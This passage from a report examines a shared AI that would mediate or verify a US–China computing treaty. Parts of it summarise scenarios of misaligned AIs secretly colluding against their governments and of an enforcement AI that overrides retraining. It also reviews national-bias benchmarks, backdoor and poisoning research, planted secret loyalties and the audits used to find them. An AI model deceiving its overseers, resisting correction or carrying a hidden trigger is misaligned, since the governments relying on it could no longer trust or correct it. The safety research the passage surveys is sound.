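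Maas and Olasunkanmi mainly discuss agents that each belong to one state, with the treaty as a limit on that state's orders. For an AI shared by two states, following the treaty could instead be the whole aim. The system would apply the agreed inspection schedule without having to judge which schedule serves the two states best.

This avoids several of the earlier problems. The states don't have to tell the system their private scores, and the text doesn't change when one side's predictions turn out well. The states would still exaggerate, but only while negotiating the treaty, when diplomats expect it. They could also keep some of the gains from betting by writing the bet into a clause, such as one requiring extra inspections after two suspect reports, so B would know in advance exactly when it would lose ground.

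The proposal depends on developers being able to make an AI follow a treaty reliably. Maas and Olasunkanmi qualify it with "if technically and legally feasible", and point to AI systems' growing ability to reason about law. They also mention Defense Llama, Scale AI's military model, which the company marketed as trained on data that includes the norms of international humanitarian law. As with a model spec, someone would still have to check that the trained model obeys the treaty.

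Maas and Olasunkanmi want international law to treat an AI agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it. If two states deployed the system together, each might then share responsibility for a wrongful ruling against itself.

### A successor that replaces both sides' AI

A treaty-following system would achieve little if either state could switch it off and go back to its own AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop, describes a way to prevent this. The United States and China each have a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and the two AIs design a successor called Consensus-1. In one version of the story, its overriding duty is to enforce a treaty, and it comes with chips that can run nothing else. Both countries then replace their old chips with these in stages.

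Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that this removes the need for trust or goodwill between the states. If one of them broke the deal when the replacement was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already ran the new AI, along with all of its rival's. If each state had 100 units of infrastructure, that would be 70 units against 130.

The calculation changes if one state is much stronger. At one point in the scenario, the leading American company has five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival. If computing power measured strength, the United States would have 350 units against 250 at the same stage and would keep its advantage until the replacement was 40 per cent complete. Replacing the most important chips first, as Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest, would shorten this dangerous period.

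They also set two conditions: developers must first solve the problem of steering AI systems much smarter than people, and each state must be able to monitor whether the other is really replacing its chips. They consider binding such a system to a treaty impossible today, but expect it to become easy once developers can make a superintelligence follow a model spec, since a treaty is another text to follow.

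The first condition fails in both of the scenario's endings. In one, both AIs secretly have aims of their own. Consensus-1 inherits those aims and eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the American AI is loyal but the Chinese one isn't. The two AIs agree on a public treaty as a decoy, and the machinery built to enforce it secretly enforces a different bargain. The Chinese AI betrays its government in exchange for a share of the resources in space, and a coup later brings down the Communist Party.

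*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario from AI Futures Project, describes an American AI with hidden aims that lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The copy merges with a Chinese AI so that neither can betray the other. Washington shuts down the original after American tests suggest that it is dangerous, but most Chinese experts doubt the results, partly because their own AI encourages them to.

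These stories show how a co-designed successor could go wrong, but they don't show how likely that is. Kokotajlo and colleagues present theirs as a forecast, not a recommendation. Co-design doesn't require AIs to do the bargaining, since diplomats could write the treaty and engineers from both countries could build the system together.

Consensus-1's duty to the treaty also overrides any later orders or attempts to retrain it. This protects it from tampering by either state, but it would stop the two governments from correcting a mistake together, and nobody could overrule the system's reading of the treaty. A safer version would let them change the system by joint agreement.

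### What the text leaves open

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP without defining a run. A company trains a model with 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses another 0.4 × 10^24 to fine-tune it. The company has broken the treaty if this counts as one run, but not if it counts as two.

As one option, Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having the AI apply the usual rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Here, the ordinary meaning of "run" might favour the company, while the purpose of limiting powerful models favours its accuser. The system would have to choose between these readings, and a slight national bias could determine which it chose. The losing state would struggle to prove the bias, because a fair interpreter could have chosen either reading.

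Another option is for the treaty to set its own rules of interpretation and create an arbitration panel with members from both states and from third countries. The shared AI could settle routine cases and send unclear ones to the panel. The treaty would also have to cover what the company may do while a case is pending. If the company could continue fine-tuning, it might finish and release the model before the panel ruled. If it had to stop, a rival could halt any project by raising a doubt. The states could instead let the company finish the fine-tuning but forbid it to use the model until the panel had decided.

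## Measured national bias in current models

Each government would want to measure a shared AI's national bias before relying on the system. Researchers usually do this by changing a question's language or the country it concerns, and checking whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't.

### How the tests work

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduced BorderLines, a test of whether a model gives the same answer about a disputed territory in different languages. If the answer changes with the language, citizens of rival claimants may get different answers about who owns the territory. The paper found substantial bias, and larger models tended to do worse.

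Another method swaps the countries' names. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, wrote 79 invented incidents in which any two countries could take either role. One of them, reworded slightly and filled in with the United States and China, gives this pair:

> An American military plane flies into Chinese airspace. Chinese fighters shoot it down, and the crew die. The United States blames a navigation error. China says the plane came in on purpose. Which country acted more justifiably?

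> A Chinese military plane flies into American airspace. American fighters shoot it down, killing the crew. China blames a navigation error, but the United States says the plane came in on purpose. Which country acted more justifiably?

A model that thinks countries may shoot down intruders should side with China when China shoots down an American intruder, and with the United States when the roles are reversed. If it sides with China both times, it probably favours China.

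Bladon and Bent express the bias in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If a model gives China a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, the log-odds are about 2.2 and 0.4. Their average is 1.3, or odds of nearly 4 to 1 in China's favour. A model that always sided with the defender might score 2.2 and −2.2, which average to zero.

The models were also asked which country acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should now name the other country. If it names China again, it may be responding to the position or wording of the answers. Only 31 of the 79 incidents passed this check in at least 70 per cent of model and language combinations, and the main results use those 31. With a looser threshold of 50 per cent, 75 incidents passed and the results were in the same direction.

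### Rival accounts of the same event

For *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) collected 109 historical events from 55 conflicts involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, they wrote a neutral description and an account from each of two countries' perspectives. In the American account of the Greek Civil War, for example, the United States helped Greece defend its democracy against communism. In the Soviet account, Western powers interfered with a popular movement for independence. The model could choose either account, call both wrong or call both equally correct.

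They put each event to four models three times. Fourteen of the events set the United States against China, so each row below represents 42 answers:

| Model (country) | American account | Chinese account | Both wrong | Both equally correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 81.0% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 28.6% | 23.8% | 4.8% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31.0% | 21.4% | 9.5% | 38.1% |
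| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71.4% | 14.3% | 0% | 14.3% |

None of the four models preferred the Chinese account. The Russian model also chose the American account over the Soviet one, by 64 per cent to 28. Several of the researchers work at Russian institutions, including Sber AI, so they had no obvious national motive to find a preference for the American account.

A model may prefer one side's account because that account is more accurate, rather than because the model is biased. One side's case may also have been better written, since language models drafted some of the texts and the researchers then edited them.

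Salnikov and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the country's name from that of the content by labelling each account with the wrong country. Llama 4 Maverick then called both accounts wrong 76 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent. It may have identified the events and detected that the labels didn't match. Invented incidents avoid this problem because there is no real history to compare them with.

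### Whether the bias follows the maker

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, gives some support for the idea that a model's bias follows its maker's nationality. If it always did, a government would know which way to correct for it. The researchers had a range of popular models describe politically prominent people in the six official languages of the United Nations, then analysed the moral judgements in the descriptions. The judgements differed between models from different regions, but also between the same model's answers in different languages. The Chinese models divided into an internationally focused group and a domestically focused one.

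To find the stage of training at which the bias appears, Bladon and Bent compared seven base models with the chat models the same developers had made from them. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, went from −0.15 on China, close to neutral, to +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Six of the seven chat models had shifted in favour of their developer's country. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight.

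Apart from Qwen, the Chinese models still ended up near neutral or slightly against China. Bladon and Bent also can't rule out that the base models had preferences their questions didn't reveal. They tested small, mostly older models, with 7 to 9 billion weights.

Measured bias also varies with the kind of question. A 7-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 strongly favoured China in these incidents, while the 72-billion-weight version leaned slightly towards the American account in Salnikov and colleagues' historical disputes. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026), four models, including the newer Qwen 3, generally ranked the United States higher and China lower than a reference ranking meant to be unbiased did.

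In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models rate economic and security policies, each randomly described as supported by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini gave the same policy a lower score when it was described as supported by China or Russia. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, mostly didn't, but when Chupilkin asked it to justify its scores, it rated policies with Chinese or Russian support much lower. Asking a shared AI to explain its rulings might therefore change them.

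*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test on 12 American and 12 Chinese models, including 2026 models. It sent them requests for help with gaining power or taking it from somebody else, and swapped the nationalities of the user and the person affected. Reversing the American and Chinese sides changed the average refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points. Both the American and the Chinese models were slightly more willing to help reduce the power of someone on the American side, with the odds of refusal about 17 per cent lower overall.

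A government can't infer the direction of a model's bias from where the model was made. It would have to test that particular model on questions like those the model will face.

### When one rival's government tests the other's models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which NIST published that September, reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

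In a later CAISI test, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones because CAISI had expanded its set of questions. Its 2026 reports on two newer Chinese models don't score political narratives. The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost, and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, security and safeguards.

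CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two rivals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This gives Beijing a reason to dismiss the measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong. CAISI also counts only Chinese government talking points, so a model that repeated every American one could still get a perfect score.

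The Chinese tests described in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the newsletter ChinAI, don't check American models for pro-American bias. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, published safety ratings for 15 models, all from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu.

Testers elsewhere have mostly confirmed that Chinese models often repeat official positions. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that when the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics, they gave balanced answers only 17 to 41 per cent of the time. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that even when researchers asked about sensitive topics in other countries, such as human rights, Kimi switched to Chinese official messaging in about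 a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter.

Researchers publishing in *Nature* in May 2026 found that four American models, two Claude and two from OpenAI, were much more likely to agree with Beijing's position when asked in Chinese than in English (The Gold Report, *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI*). The researchers attribute the difference to the large share of online Chinese-language text that comes from state-run sources. A shared AI built in America could therefore favour Beijing when Chinese delegates use it in Chinese, even if nobody intended it.

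The company Vals AI tested newer models in October 2026. Ozerov (2026) reports more varied results in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*. For instance, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Ozerov counts an answer as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, favours government authority, or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept a score of zero on that scale as neutral.

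### Three standards of neutrality, and Taiwan

Measuring bias requires a standard for what counts as an unbiased answer. One standard is that the model treats like cases alike, which is what the swapped pairs measure. Another is that both sides find the answer equally acceptable. A third is that the answer doesn't affect which side gains. These standards conflict on the status of Taiwan.

Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China. Taiwan has its own elected government, and the United States doesn't formally recognise it as a state but takes no position on who is sovereign there. The computing treaty might make each government responsible for the data centres on its territory. If satellite images then suggested that a data centre in Taiwan was hosting a forbidden training run, the shared AI would have to say which government must admit the inspectors.

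The AI could treat like cases alike by applying one rule everywhere. If every self-governing territory counts as a separate state, then Taiwan and Kosovo both do, and the inspectors should ask Taipei. If only members of the United Nations count, neither does. Both rules are consistent, but they give opposite answers, and Beijing would reject the first. Swapping names can't settle which rule is fair, because no American territory has a status like Taiwan's. Bladon and Bent deliberately left Taiwan out of their incidents.

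Both governments might accept the answer that Beijing claims Taiwan, Taiwan governs itself and the treaty takes no position. But if the AI applied a firm rule to Kosovo and avoided one for Taiwan, it would be treating similar cases differently. The answer also might not satisfy everyone, since Taiwan's government has no say in what the other two find acceptable.

The wording would also leave nobody responsible for admitting the inspectors, so the training run would continue and benefit whichever side was renting the machines. Sending the inspectors through Beijing instead would strengthen China's claim, and sending them through Taipei would weaken it. Every answer available to the AI in this case, including a refusal, would help somebody.

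Questions about Taiwan's status were among those that most often led current Chinese models to avoid answering, change the subject or repeat official wording, according to tportal's *Kineski AI chatbotovi izbjegavaju politička pitanja, mijenjaju temu ili ponavljaju službene stavove*, which reports on research in the journal *PNAS Nexus*. Retraining a model to answer directly wouldn't resolve the conflict between the standards. The negotiators could resolve it by agreeing a clause that names the inspectors for data centres in Taiwan and states that the arrangement does not affect the island's status, so that the AI would only have to apply the clause.

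### Attempts to reduce the bias

The simplest way to try to reduce bias is to tell the model to be fair. When Salnikov and colleagues added a sentence asking for an unbiased answer free of stereotypes, GPT-4o-mini's preference for the American account over the Chinese one rose from 81 to 83 per cent. Bladon and Bent had more success telling Qwen 2.5 to answer as neutrally as possible. Its preference for China on the "more justifiably" question fell from odds of about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1, which is still a large bias.

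Instructions can also make the bias worse. When Salnikov and colleagues told the four models to answer as a Chinese patriot, the models chose the Chinese account over the American one 93 to 100 per cent of the time. Whoever writes a shared AI's standing instructions could therefore undo any fairness found in testing.

Another option is to hide which countries are involved. Bladon and Bent tried this with invented names, and Qwen still rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest. Labels such as "State 1" would remove that clue, but a document's language or the make of a country's chips might still reveal which country it is. A treaty verifier would also need some of those details.

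Further training might change a model more deeply than instructions do, but the evidence is mixed. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency found in *Guided Intelligence* that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official messaging. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) describes a model that researchers made by distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. The original DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's answer was that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such camps. A distilled model therefore need not inherit all of the original's censorship, but this answer doesn't show that the new model is neutral.

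If Bladon and Bent are right that most of the bias appears after the base model is trained, two governments could start from a base model and agree on every later step. They would have to choose the examples and grading rules together and retest the model after each round. This would be slow, but it would focus the work on the stage where the bias seems to enter. It would not remove a bias that someone had planted in the base model.

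### What an even score would mean in a negotiation

An even score on a large set of swapped cases is good evidence against a strong bias on cases of the same kind, but an average across many countries can hide a strong bias between two rivals. Yi 1.5, a Chinese model, scored −0.72 on China across all of Bladon and Bent's comparisons with other countries, which looks like a mild bias against China. In comparisons with the United States alone, the model favoured China by 1.43, or about 4 to 1.

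Measured bias also depends on whether a model reasons before it answers. Most of Bladon and Bent's scores come from the probabilities a model gives to each option before it has written anything. When they let the models write a sentence or two of reasoning first, Qwen's log-odds in China's favour fell from 2.91 to 0.84, and it chose China about as often as it chose China's opponents. Gemma, a Google model, became more biased, with its log-odds moving from −1.01 to −4.65. Martorell and colleagues switched reasoning off, so the small gaps they found may not hold for a system that reasons before it answers.

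The two delegations would probably also use different languages. Salnikov and colleagues found that language made little difference, but CAISI's scores for Kimi differed by 19 points between Chinese and English. A model that seemed even-handed in English could still give the Chinese delegation a different account of the same clause.

None of these researchers placed a model between two parties and followed a whole negotiation. A model that judged every test case fairly could still, as a mediator, press one side harder for concessions or word its summaries so that one side's demands sounded more reasonable. If a verifier cleared one country 1.7 percentage points more often than the other, that country would get one or two extra clearances in every 100 cases. That might be tolerable for routine paperwork, but one of the extra clearances could be for a forbidden training run.

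A more useful test would give the system the same kind of work it would do in practice. The two governments could write several hundred mock disputes with realistic data-centre records, then run each one in both languages, first as written and then with the countries swapped, using the system's actual instructions. Each government could keep its own cases secret until the day of the test so that the developers couldn't train the model to pass them.

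## What a rival can check when the weights are open

A rival could run tests like these in private if the builder published the model's weights. If an American firm published the treaty verifier's weights, for example, Chinese engineers could download them, load them onto their own machines and disconnect those machines from every network.

If the weights are open, Chinese testers can check the model's competence and impartiality more thoroughly than a joint test would allow. They can give it records from Chinese military training runs whose true size they know, which they would never show an American tester. They can also swap the countries' names in thousands of cases to see whether its answers change. If the model were available only over the internet, the firm running it could give them a cleaner version than the one it used for the treaty.

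Open weights also help each government recognise the model it approved. It can compute a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single weight, and compare it with the hash of any other copy. A match doesn't prove that the machine issuing the rulings is running that file. Checking that would require inspecting the machine.

Open weights let a government ask its own copy of the system for advice without revealing its concerns to anyone abroad. But a system acting as mediator or verifier has to read both states' secrets, and publishing its weights does nothing to protect those secrets.

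The builder state can't recall published weights, so it can't cut off a rival that has them and enough chips to run them. The rival can also keep using the version it approved and ignore later updates. Any flaws in that version would remain, though, and it would have no information about chips designed after its training.

The engineers could retrain their copy, for example to reduce a national bias they had found, but the United States would then have to trust a model that China had altered. Either government could also use its copy to practise cheating by trying millions of falsified records until one produced a finding of "no breach".

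### What the weights leave out

The file doesn't include the model's training text, the rules its graders followed or the reasons for choosing them. Even a suspicious finding may not reveal what the builder intended. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on a backdoor research programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. They found that models can develop weaknesses like backdoors without an attacker, by learning false shortcuts from their data, such as always associating cows with grass. If Chinese engineers found a phrase that made the verifier clear any data centre, they couldn't tell from the weights alone whether an American had planted it.

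Testing can't cover every input either. If a trigger were eight tokens long and the model had a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there would be 10^40 possible triggers. A laboratory that tried a billion a second would need more than 10^23 years to try them all.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty to a politician in several models. Testers who could only question the models failed to find it unless they knew whom it served, and seldom found it even then. Inspecting the training data exposed it. China would have an obvious suspect to test for, but not the training data.

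Someone outside the company that builds a model could also plant a backdoor in it, because developers take much of their training data from the public web, where outsiders can add to it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They found that a small number of poisoned documents could plant a backdoor, and that this number was roughly the same at every size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models switch to gibberish, and a subtle slant in treaty rulings might be harder to plant, but an American firm could still publish a compromised model without knowing it.

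### The undetectable backdoor theorem

A more basic worry is that some backdoors might be impossible to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain models and inspectors. Its theorems cover classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, as a treaty verifier does when it answers "breach" or "no breach". A dishonest trainer can deliver a classifier and keep a secret key, which lets the trainer get any answer it wants by slightly changing the input. For example, it could turn "breach" into "no breach" by changing a few insignificant digits in a log.

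If an inspector can only ask questions and read the answers, the trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier that the inspector cannot efficiently tell from a clean one. "Efficiently" means in a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them.

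An inspector with the weights is in a better position, because the proof that a backdoor can be undetectable then covers only networks with one hidden layer (a single layer of units between input and output), trained by particular methods that use random features. In such networks, a backdoor can be undetectable even to an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. One version of the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers already rely on this assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The other assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables, a problem called sparse PCA.

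Current language models have many layers, all of them trained, so the theorem doesn't settle whether such a model could hide a backdoor from a state that has its weights. Even if the state noticed something odd in the weights, it might not be able to set off the backdoor. In the construction that works for any classifier, someone without the key can't feasibly find a single input that the backdoor affects, even if they can read the whole model.

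Later work has extended the theorem to some deeper networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a trainer can hide a backdoor that even unlimited computing power couldn't reliably detect. With the key, the trainer can make two very different inputs produce almost the same output. The proof requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and later layers that don't greatly magnify or shrink differences between inputs. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions. Other cryptographers extended the 2022 result to some language models in 2024, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider their method far from practical. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that in the lattice-based version of the 2022 theorem, an outsider without the key could manipulate the classifier more strongly than the trainer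 could with it.

An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who add labelled examples to teach the model a secret rule for when to misbehave. If those examples are enough to teach the model the rule, an inspector with the same number of examples could train a second model in the same way and recover the rule. This helps against outsiders who poison web pages, although the inspector would first have to obtain examples of the trigger. It helps less against the builder, who also controls the weights and the random numbers used in training.

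### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing one to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The paper illustrates the idea with a program that adds and subtracts but gets a random 15 per cent of questions wrong. Suppose the program keeps only the last two digits of each answer, and a user wants to know 20 + 30. Instead of asking directly, the user picks a random number, such as 47, and asks for 20 + 47 and 30 − 47. The first answer is 67. The second is −17, to which the program adds 100 to get 83. The user then asks for 67 + 83 and gets 50. All three answers will be right about 61 per cent of the time, so if the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, an error is very unlikely.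 An attacker who had rigged the answer to 20 + 30 would gain little, because that question would almost never come up.

The proofs apply only where the true answers closely follow certain regular patterns, such as linear or polynomial functions. Nobody has shown that rulings on suspicious data centres follow such a pattern. Chip-hour totals do, but an ordinary program that both states can read could calculate them.

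In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse adding random noise to each input, so that a small, carefully chosen change no longer has a reliable effect. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs. Two states using a model to verify a treaty could instead convert all records to a fixed format before the model reads them. That would leave little room for a trigger phrase, but a particular pattern of chip use could still serve as the trigger.

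### What searches for backdoors have found

The theorems describe the worst case, and many backdoors are easier to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner collects these fragments and searches them for likely triggers. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because an approximate version often activates the backdoor too. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean models.

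A result like that could change a state's decision. In the earlier arbiter example, p, the probability of honesty, was 0.89, just short of the 0.9 needed, because the system might have a backdoor that ordinary tests can't trigger. A clean scan would raise p to about 0.985 if the scanner caught 88 per cent of such backdoors, but would leave it at 0.89 if the scanner caught none.

A builder state's engineers could push the scanner's performance towards the lower figure by testing their backdoor against it before release. Microsoft tried the scanner on models with up to 14 billion weights and warns that it may miss some kinds of backdoor. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, but the response would vary if a backdoor only biased close rulings.

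Other detection methods have similar gaps. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found signs that backdoors planted early in training may use components the model also uses for ordinary tasks, so methods that look for anomalies could miss them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds phrases close to a trigger. In a model triggered by a deployment marker, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highly. None of them set off the backdoor, but inspectors would at least learn which topic to investigate. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5 per cent accuracy, but it tested only one model, which was already known to have a backdoor.

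Reese and colleagues found that searching the weights for statistical signs of a backdoor became much less effective as models grew. Working backwards from a model's behaviour to the backdoor's trigger did better but took more computing power. They call large language models a "security crisis" because the possible text inputs are too numerous for traditional detection methods. They conclude that defenders can't be certain they have removed a backdoor completely. China therefore couldn't safely assume that retraining its copy had removed any backdoor.

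### Publishing the data and code as well

Developers who publish a model's weights often keep its training data and code private, but a fully open model comes with all three. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed mainly by the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its developers published the weights, the training code and the scripts for preparing the data. With a model like this, a rival could measure how much of the data came from each country, search the data for planted documents and try to repeat the training.

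Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an older form of the problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. Programmers write source code, which people can read and a program called a compiler translates into machine instructions. Thompson showed how a rigged compiler could add a backdoor to a program whose source code was clean. It could also rig new versions of itself compiled from clean source code, so reading the compiler's source code wouldn't expose the problem. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

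David A. Wheeler developed a way to check whether a compiler matches its source code. An inspector compiles that source code with an independent compiler, uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. A rival could try something similar with a fully open model by running the published training code on the published data and comparing the resulting weights with the published ones.

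The comparison is harder for AI. Chips round their arithmetic and may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so repeating a training run honestly usually produces different weights unless engineers take special care. The rival might have to compare how the two models behave, and could miss a difference that appears only on rare inputs. If someone had poisoned the published data to plant a backdoor, the second model would probably have it too.

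Training also uses random numbers. For the one-hidden-layer networks in the 2022 theorem, Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering with these numbers alone. Publishing them afterwards wouldn't help, because an inspector couldn't tell them from untampered ones. Instead, the rival could supply the numbers itself, or several computers could generate them together, as long as at least one followed the agreed procedure.

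### What repeating the training would cost

Suppose an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour. Repeating a training run the size of gpt-oss-120B's, about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would take roughly 3.5 million chip-hours and cost about $7 million. If a frontier model took 100 times as much computation, repeating its training would cost about $700 million and occupy 100,000 chips for almost five months. A major power could afford that, but China might struggle to get the chips under American export controls. Even the smaller run would exceed the draft agreement's limit on training runs, so the two governments would have to make an exception.

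Repeating only part of the training would cost less. Souly and colleagues could resume training a 6.9-billion-weight version of the open model Pythia from its halfway point because its developers had published the code and copies of the model saved during training. If a builder saved 1,000 such copies of a frontier model, a rival could repeat 50 of the stretches between them for about $35 million. Rounding differences should stay small over a short stretch, which would make the weights easier to compare. The rival would have only a 5 per cent chance of checking the right stretch if the builder had tampered with just one, but about a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one if the builder had tampered with 60.

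### The cost of publication

Publishing the weights gives the model to everyone, including criminals and the rival's armed forces, and any of them could retrain it to remove its safeguards. In an October 2026 example from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

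But a mediator may not need to be a frontier model. If its builder started from an already public model, publishing the result would give away only what the builder had added, such as skill at reading chip records. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cyber capabilities, it put the gap at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the overall gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. Even with a lag of eight months, the builder would have a capable model to start from.

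GLM-5.3 had the highest cyber score of any open model in that comparison. If the two governments started from a Chinese model like this one, the United States would be the one searching the weights for a backdoor.

Whether an open model would be good enough also depends on the models used to deceive it. A state could use its best closed model to design false records that fool the verifier, and a frozen verifier would fall further behind the best closed models each month. Replacing the verifier every year would narrow the gap, but both governments would have to repeat their checks each time.

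The two governments could also exchange the weights privately. That would keep the model from criminals and other states, but also from independent researchers who might find a backdoor that both governments had missed.

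## Looking inside the model for a hidden loyalty

A state that has the shared AI's weights can also examine what happens inside the model while it answers. The weights stay fixed, but each input produces a new set of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it passes through the model's layers. Interpretability is the attempt to infer from these numbers what a model represents or aims at. If the treaty verifier clears an American data centre, its activations might indicate whether the owner's nationality affected the verdict, which the answer alone would not show.

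### Three ways to read a model

One method breaks the activations into features, patterns that each correspond to something a person can name. Researchers record a model's activations on a large body of text and train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each set of activations by adding a few patterns from a large stock. They label each pattern by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. A feature for "American company" would be unremarkable in a verifier reading an American record. But inspectors would have evidence that nationality had influenced the verdict if suppressing that feature changed it.

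A probe is a simpler tool that tests for one thing, such as whether a model is stating something it represents as false. Researchers collect honest and false statements, record the model's activations for each, and train a small program to tell the two groups apart. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a set of about 163,000 labelled conversations for this purpose. To check an answer, they often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and score the activations twice, once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No". They use the difference between the scores, so a topic that raises both doesn't cause an alarm.

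An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked one whether a model believed it was in a test or in real use. They asked with the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), such oracles matched or beat the best text-only methods on two of three tasks of finding what a model had learned to hide.

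### What auditors have found so far

Researchers test these methods by planting a secret in a model and asking people who don't know it to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) with a model trained to exploit flaws in how it was graded and hide that it did so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four teams found the objective. According to Lamerton and Roger, sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

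Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is close to what a rival would fear in a shared AI. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. With conversation alone, it identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent without using activations.

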